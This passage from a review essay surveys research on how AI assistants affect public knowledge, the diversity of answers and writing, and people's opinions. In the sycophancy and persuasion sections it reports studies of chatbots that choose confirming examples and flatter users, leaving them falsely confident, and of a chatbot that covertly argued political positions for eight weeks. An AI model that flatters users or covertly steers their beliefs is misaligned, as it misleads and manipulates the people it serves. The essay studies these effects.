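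The outcome depends on how sharply people cut their effort when the reward for extra effort falls. The results differ on either side of an elasticity of 4, at which a 10% fall in that reward reduces effort by about a third. Below 4, general knowledge recovers from any level above zero, though more accurate advice lowers the level at which it settles. Above 4, it recovers only if it starts above a threshold, which rises as advice becomes more accurate. If the advice is accurate enough, knowledge then collapses from any starting point.

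The number 4 comes from comparing the effort people make with the effort needed to offset drift when little knowledge remains. When precision X is close to zero, the effort needed is proportional to X², and the effort people choose is proportional to X raised to half the elasticity. The two exponents are equal when the elasticity is 4. With an elasticity of 6, people choose effort proportional to X³, which shrinks faster than X² as X approaches zero, so they no longer replace the knowledge the community loses.

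Better advice can therefore leave people worse off. Improving advice that is already good brings little benefit, while losing general knowledge does more damage the scarcer that knowledge becomes. Under the paper's assumptions, welfare eventually falls as accuracy rises, even when the elasticity is below 4. Everyone in the model already gives the assistant's advice exactly the weight it deserves, so teaching users to judge assistants better would not solve the problem. It arises because users stop contributing to the general knowledge that others use.

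Acemoglu and colleagues propose that a regulator suppress personalized AI advice until general knowledge recovers, and then cap the accuracy of that advice. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, object that no developer has an incentive to make its own product worse, and that governments would struggle to define accuracy or enforce a cap across borders. They prefer Acemoglu and colleagues' other remedy of finding better ways to pool what people learn, for example through public forums. Better pooling always raises welfare in the model. The experiments with hints also suggest building assistants that give accurate help but leave users some of the work.

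### Objections and evidence

The model's prediction of collapse depends on how strongly people's effort to learn responds to an assistant's accuracy, an elasticity that nobody has measured. Kallel and El Louadi expect it to vary between fields. Doctors and engineers have licenses, legal liability and reputations to protect, so they may keep learning even when an assistant answers well. People might also put the effort they save into harder problems and publish what they find. The experiments on fractions don't settle this because they measure only how people perform after using an assistant. Kallel and El Louadi suggest comparing teams or firms that adopt assistants at different times and tracking how much each contributes to public repositories.

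Hollis Robbins objects in *Your LLM needs a grandmother* that everyone in the model is alike. Real communities include older experts who teach, edit and maintain standards because they care about their successors or their reputations. An assistant that gives good personal advice does not remove those motives. Adding these experts to the model provides a steady supply of public knowledge, so the stock can no longer fall to zero.

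This is a good argument against total collapse, but a weaker one against decline. In a similar case, where AI itself supplies some general knowledge, Acemoglu and colleagues find that the stock of knowledge stays above zero but that more accurate advice still lowers it. The supply of experts may not be steady either, since today's experts were once beginners who had to work things out for themselves.

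The baseline model also assumes AI adds nothing to general knowledge, which is untrue of some systems. Kallel and El Louadi cite AlphaFold, whose predictions of protein structures are now available to every biologist. Assistants can also make it easier to turn a private solution into public documentation. If these effects are strong enough, general knowledge could grow as AI improves. The effects are likely to be strongest in fields such as mathematics, where computers can check results, and weakest where checking is slow or requires people to observe the world.

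Public contributions have fallen on at least some sites. Kallel and El Louadi cite a study by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues (2024), which found that questions on Stack Overflow fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT's release, relative to comparable platforms. Acemoglu and colleagues cite a similar pattern on Wikipedia, where people read and write less on subjects that ChatGPT covers well. Both findings fit the step in the model where private answers replace public contributions. They do not show that general knowledge has declined, because programmers may be recording the same solutions in company wikis or private chats, though that would still be a loss to anyone without access to them.

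Kallel and El Louadi also propose checking whether AI advice eventually gets worse in fields where people depend on it heavily, since AI systems learn from public knowledge. Such a check would be useful, but it would not test the baseline model, in which the advice stays accurate and people lose the general knowledge they need to use it.

### Replacing many sources with one

Even if people keep contributing, public knowledge also depends on who combines the contributions. Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, model people who each start with one piece of evidence and then repeatedly average their beliefs with those of people they listen to. An AI aggregator trains on the whole population's beliefs and gives back a combined answer, which people include in their averages. Everyone eventually agrees, and the shared belief is better the closer it is to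 the average of all the original evidence. If the aggregator retrains quickly, it learns from beliefs it has already shaped. Beyond a certain retraining speed, no way of weighting people's beliefs in its training reliably improves on having no aggregator across a range of plausible communities.

The paper then compares one global aggregator with several specialized ones, such as local newspapers or community websites. In a simple example, a fishing town knows about fish stocks and a farming town knows about soil. The correct belief on each topic is 1, and the informed town starts at 1 while the other starts at 0. A global aggregator uses the same weights for both topics. If the fishing town has 70% of the influence, everyone settles at 0.7 on fish and 0.3 on soil, so the errors are 0.3 and 0.7. Giving the farming town more influence reduces the soil error and increases the fish error by the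 same amount, so the total is always 1.

The errors also add up to 1 when there is no aggregator. Specialized aggregators, each trained on the town that knows its topic, reduce both errors, so their total is less than 1. A global aggregator that replaces them must therefore do worse on at least one topic. It may do better on the other, and the theorem doesn't establish which topic matters more.

This result is concerning if a few assistants replace local newspapers and specialist forums, even if they answer most questions well. But it depends on the aggregator using the same weights for every topic. A real assistant with retrieval can consult medical journals about a drug and a local paper about a town council, which makes it more like a collection of specialized aggregators. It can do this only while those sources exist, and they may not survive if assistants draw away their readers and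 contributors. Acemoglu and colleagues leave the case of several competing global aggregators to future research. Whether a handful of assistants would do better than one probably depends on how much their answers differ.

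## Whether assistants narrow people's views

If the leading assistants give much the same answers, people gain little by having several to choose from. But similar answers do not necessarily make users more alike. Assistants could affect how similarly people write, what information they receive or what they think, and evidence for one of these effects is not evidence for the others. For example, two neighbors who use ChatGPT to polish their letters to the council may write in a similar style but still want the council to do opposite things.

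### Why answers converge

Models that learn from much of the same public text tend to favor what is common in it, and training on human approval then narrows the range of their answers further. If raters prefer a familiar answer even slightly, a model that always gives it will score higher than one that sometimes gives another. Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026) review earlier research in *Narrowing the Horizon* and report that it most consistently attributes uniform output to this later stage, known as post-training.

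In their own experiment, the researchers took eight families of openly released models and compared the base versions, which had only been pretrained, with the versions that developers had trained further. Each model answered 64 differently worded questions about the best way to tackle climate change, 50 times each, and the researchers sorted the proposed solutions into 48 topics. Post-training made the models propose renewable energy far more often and changes to the economic or political system less often. The odds of mentioning renewable energy were about 45 times higher in the large post-trained models than in the small base models. At that ratio, a topic that appears in half of a base model's answers would appear in about 98% of the post-trained model's. Questions about poverty and homelessness produced a similar pattern, with more answers about universal basic income and fewer about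 reforming landlordship.

Some of this narrowing is useful, since post-training also removes toxic and irrelevant text. The questions may make the rest look greater than it is. One prompt required the model to name the best solution in a single sentence, which left out nearly everything else that a longer answer might include.

As model-written text spreads across the web, later models learn from it, and small losses of variety can build up. Suppose 1% of the texts on a subject express a minority view, and a model that has learned this rate perfectly writes 100 new texts. There is a 37% chance that none of them will express the view. If none do, a later model trained only on those 100 texts could not recover it.

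Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, tested whether several models trained on their own output deteriorate less than a single model does. They trained small language models on Wikipedia text, had them write continuations, and retrained them on those continuations for ten rounds. They compared a single model trained on all the data with groups of 2, 4 or 16 models that divided the same amount among them. The single model did best at first but soon deteriorated. The group of four had the best average performance over the ten rounds.

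The experiment measured how well the models predicted real Wikipedia text, not the range of opinions they could express. The main tests used models with about 125 million parameters, far fewer than commercial models have, and retrained them entirely on model output. Commercial developers still have plenty of human writing to train on, so the results illustrate the mechanism but cannot be used to predict how fast it would work in practice.

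### Measuring the range of answers

Counting the different claims a model makes would be misleading if it made one of them nearly all the time. Ecologists have the same problem when one species dominates a forest, and Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, borrow their solution. They calculate an effective number of claims:

effective number = exp(−Σ p ln p)

Here p is each distinct claim's share of the output, and the expression in parentheses is the Shannon entropy. Four equally common claims give an effective number of 4. If one claim has a share of 85% and the other three have 5% each, the entropy is about 0.59 and the effective number is about 1.8, which is less variety than two equally common claims would give.

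Wright and colleagues gave 27 models 200 differently worded requests on each of 155 topics, including people and events from 12 countries. They used software to split the 1.7 million responses into 70 million claims and group claims with the same meaning. For comparison, they did the same with the top 40 Google results for each topic.

The diversity of models' claims has generally risen from one generation to the next, except in the Qwen family. This counts against the fear that models are becoming steadily more uniform. However, every model gave a narrower range of claims than the search results did. GPT-5, the most diverse model, averaged 2,621 effective claims per topic, while search averaged 3,110, or 18.7% more. The true gap for these models is probably larger, because the sample captured less of the variety in the search results than in the models' output. Models newer than GPT-5, which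 dates from 2025, may have narrowed the gap.

Models working from memory averaged about 940 effective claims, and retrieval added about 660. The benefit varied by topic, perhaps because the researchers ran their searches from the United States, and American topics were among those that gained most. Larger models produced less varied claims than smaller ones, possibly because they memorize more of their training text. For five of the eight countries that Wright and colleagues checked against Wikipedia, the models' claims reflected the English pages more than the local-language pages.

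These figures describe what a whole population could learn by asking in many ways. A single user usually reads one answer, and few people read 40 search results, so the gap in what people see could be quite different. The measure also counts false claims the same as true ones, so some of the web's extra variety may be mistakes.

### Writing and ideas

The evidence of homogenization is strongest for style. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, *Nature Human Behaviour*, 2025) analyzed more than 880,000 texts, mostly Reddit stories, local news articles and computer science abstracts from 2018 onward. In all three collections, the complexity of the writing varied less from text to text after ChatGPT's release. The timing does not prove that assistants were responsible, and the abstracts had been growing more alike before the release.

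For a more direct test, Sourati and colleagues had GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro and Llama 3 rewrite 2,000 texts from before ChatGPT. They report that rewriting preserved the core content but reduced the variance in complexity by 21–50%. One exception was that the variance rose when Llama 3 corrected the grammar of the abstracts, though this could be due to chance. All three models are now several generations old.

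In further tests, software that guessed writers' political affiliation was less accurate on rewritten texts and labeled more Republicans as Democrats. The writers' politics had not changed, so similar prose is poor evidence that people hold similar opinions.

Assistants may alter content more than Sourati and colleagues found. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, took essays about self-driving cars that 86 students had written in 2021 and asked three models to revise them using an expert's feedback. The students' own revisions had been small and varied in direction. The models made larger changes and pushed the essays in a common direction, even when asked only to correct the grammar. One student had written that the perks of self-driving cars did not outweigh the cons. When Claude Haiku corrected the grammar, it reversed the claim, writing that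 the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits. An automatic comparison of whole texts, which is how Sourati and colleagues checked content, might barely detect this reversal because the two versions use such similar words.

Abdulhai and colleagues also asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness, and let 55 of them use a model. Essays that took no side were nearly 70% more common among heavy users, who let the model write much of the text. But they chose to do this, and people without a firm opinion may be more likely to make that choice. People may also submit a neutral essay without changing their own opinion.

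In creative work, AI seems to make people's ideas somewhat more alike. An influential study by Doshi and Hauser (2024) found that generative AI made individual writers more creative but made their work as a group less diverse. Writers who had struggled before gained the most, according to culturefuturist's *Generative AI and the Homogenization Trap*. De Rooij and Biskjaer (2026), in *Does generative AI make us think alike?*, combined 61 results from 19 studies and found a small homogenizing effect, which was stronger when the task left less room for different ideas. *Generative AI makes creative output more homogeneous* (2026), a conference paper on the same analysis, reports an overall effect of about a third of a standard deviation.

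PsyPost's *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* reports that the effect also occurs outside the laboratory. De Rooij and Biskjaer compare it to fixation, in which seeing an example limits what people think of next. They suggest that the effect may continue after people stop using the software.

### How agreement can create false confidence

Sycophancy could have the opposite effect, because an assistant that agrees with everyone gives different users different answers. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) studied sycophancy with a version of the psychologist Peter Wason's 1960 number puzzle. The researchers showed 557 people the numbers 2-4-6 and asked them to find the hidden rule, which was that all three numbers must be even. In each of three rounds, participants told a chatbot running GPT-5.1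 their current guess and rated their confidence in that guess. After each of the first two rounds, the chatbot gave them a new set of numbers.

If someone guesses that the numbers must rise by two, a chatbot that replies with 8-10-12 appears to confirm the guess, whereas 2-8-14 would show that it is too narrow. When the chatbot used a prepared list of random even numbers, 29.5% of participants found the rule. With GPT-5.1's default behavior only 5.9% did, about the same as the 8.4% when the chatbot was told to confirm every guess. Confidence rose by 5.4 points out of 100 with the default chatbot and fell by 56.8 with the random numbers. When the chatbot was told to flatter participants but not to choose confirming examples, 11.8% found the rule, which suggests that the examples did more harm than the praise.

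Even a perfectly rational person can be misled this way. Suppose 10 sets of numbers fit the rule "even numbers rising by two", 100 fit the rule "any even numbers", and a user thinks the two rules are equally likely. If the chatbot were choosing at random from the sets that fit the true rule, 8-10-12 would be ten times as likely under the narrow rule as under the broad one. Seeing it should then raise the user's confidence in the narrow rule from 50% to 91%, and a second such example should raise it to 99%. But the chatbot chose these numbers to match the user's guess. They would have appeared whichever rule was true, so they are not evidence for either. Batista and Griffiths show mathematically that such users make no progress toward the truth on average, while each becomes surer of their own guess.

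The puzzle is unusually likely to produce this effect. The true rule is broader than many people's guesses, so the chatbot can give examples that fit those guesses without breaking the rule. Participants also learn nothing from the chatbot except the examples, whereas an assistant advising on a real decision usually also supplies facts and arguments the user had not considered.

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, examined the net effect of these influences. Their 1,500 participants made decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money, how much to give to someone else and whether to support a public policy. Before each decision, participants stated which way they were leaning, and then either decided alone or talked to a chatbot first. The chatbot was sycophantic, offering 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Even so, it brought people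 who leaned in opposite directions 0.22 standard deviations closer together. Of 249 researchers asked to predict the result, 82.3% expected the chatbot to drive people apart.

A more sycophantic version brought people together less than the ordinary chatbot did, but it did not leave them further apart than if they had decided alone. Participants found it less useful and less enjoyable, so developers may have little commercial reason to add more flattery. The ordinary chatbot slightly improved accuracy on tasks with a right answer, which suggests that its information outweighed its bias.

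Convergence in people's views could count as less polarization or as more homogenization. It is usually good for people to converge on a correct answer, but on a question of values, convergence may mean they are adopting the assistant's preferences. Conlon and Schwardmann found no significant difference in convergence between objective and subjective tasks, so correcting mistakes is unlikely to explain all of it.

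### Whether political opinions move

Research has found little evidence that ordinary assistants entrench political views. Conlon and Schwardmann cite an experiment by Rathje and colleagues (2025) in which standard models had no effect on attitudes to four highly polarized issues, though deliberately sycophantic versions sometimes did. In *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, a chatbot tried to strengthen some participants' views on subjects such as housing and immigration and to weaken others'. The conversations made people less confident in their views for up to 21 days, but there was no sign that the chatbot could make them more confident.

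An assistant can change people's minds in a conversation devoted to a chosen topic. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) describes conversations about UK policies with a median length of 14 minutes. Tadepalli (2026) reports in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that the AI systems moved opinions about 5 points more than champion debaters and professional canvassers did.

Much of assistants' power to persuade seems to come from evidence. In *Just the Facts* (2026), a chatbot that offered facts and counterarguments, without being told to persuade, reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 11.6 points. A chatbot told to persuade did about as well, while one that had to persuade without evidence did far worse.

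To test persuasion in everyday use, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, assigned 3,160 people to different chatbots for eight weeks. One chatbot secretly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally, and moved opinion by the equivalent of only 1 percentage point. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had a single openly persuasive conversation, which moved opinion by 21 points. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the threat to democracy, because a chatbot cannot force anyone to have such a conversation. Tadepalli also argues that the persuasive power measured in studies has not shown up in the wider world.

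This experiment is good evidence against the concern in the DeepMind chapter that a propagandist could gradually shift voters' opinions through a compromised assistant. It is less reassuring about people who discuss politics with an assistant every day, because the covert chatbot could argue only when its users raised the subject. It also did not test whether sycophancy entrenches opinions, since the chatbot disagreed with its users. A comparable test of that would need a chatbot that agreed with its users for eight weeks.

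### Widening the range of answers

More variety is not always an improvement. Peter and colleagues warn that maximizing it could bring back the harmful answers that post-training removes, and that someone has to decide which missing views are valuable. An answer about vaccine safety that gave half its space to a debunked claim would be more diverse but less accurate.

Developers who want a wider range can make a model choose less predictable words or consider several answers before settling on one. Hodel and West found that choosing words more randomly and adding 10% human-written text in each round both slowed their models' decline, but using several models helped more. When Peter and colleagues had four models brainstorm varied climate solutions before answering, some of the missing topics returned, though the models still rarely mentioned alternative economic systems. ClimateGPT, a model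 specialized in climate questions, kept more of the original range.

A user who checks ChatGPT against Gemini may not get a very independent second opinion, because models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all pushed the students' essays in the same direction. In Hodel and West's experiment, by contrast, each model started from different texts. Retrieval from a wide range of sources may offer a similar benefit at lower cost. Wright and colleagues found that retrieval helped most on topics where the search results were varied, and they warn that the advantage could disappear if those sources fill with AI-written text.

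An assistant can also present competing views itself, but doing so may not be enough to make people reconsider. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), 83 people discussed a topic with a chatbot that always opposed them, always agreed with them or gave both sides. Opinions changed among 59% of people whose chatbot opposed them, 33% of those whose chatbot agreed and 31% of those whose chatbot gave both sides. Each group had fewer than 30 people, and only the difference between the opposing and balanced chatbots was statistically significant.

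Chatbots that disagree with users also pose risks. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), with 336 participants, found signs that people with more extreme views may hold to them more firmly when a chatbot disagrees. It may help if the disagreement comes from an unexpected source. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), each chatbot represented one of the two US parties and either disagreed with a user on its own side or agreed with a user on the other side.

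Argyle and colleagues (2025) found that persuasive AI messages moderated some people's attitudes but had weaker and less consistent effects on their goodwill toward the other side. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation* (2025), an assistant suggested messages to people discussing politics in small groups. Suggestions that focused on the relationship between participants kept the tone positive even when their opinions were far apart. The benefits of a single assistant that offers several perspectives are still uncertain, and *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026), a research agenda for such systems, calls for more experiments to confirm them.
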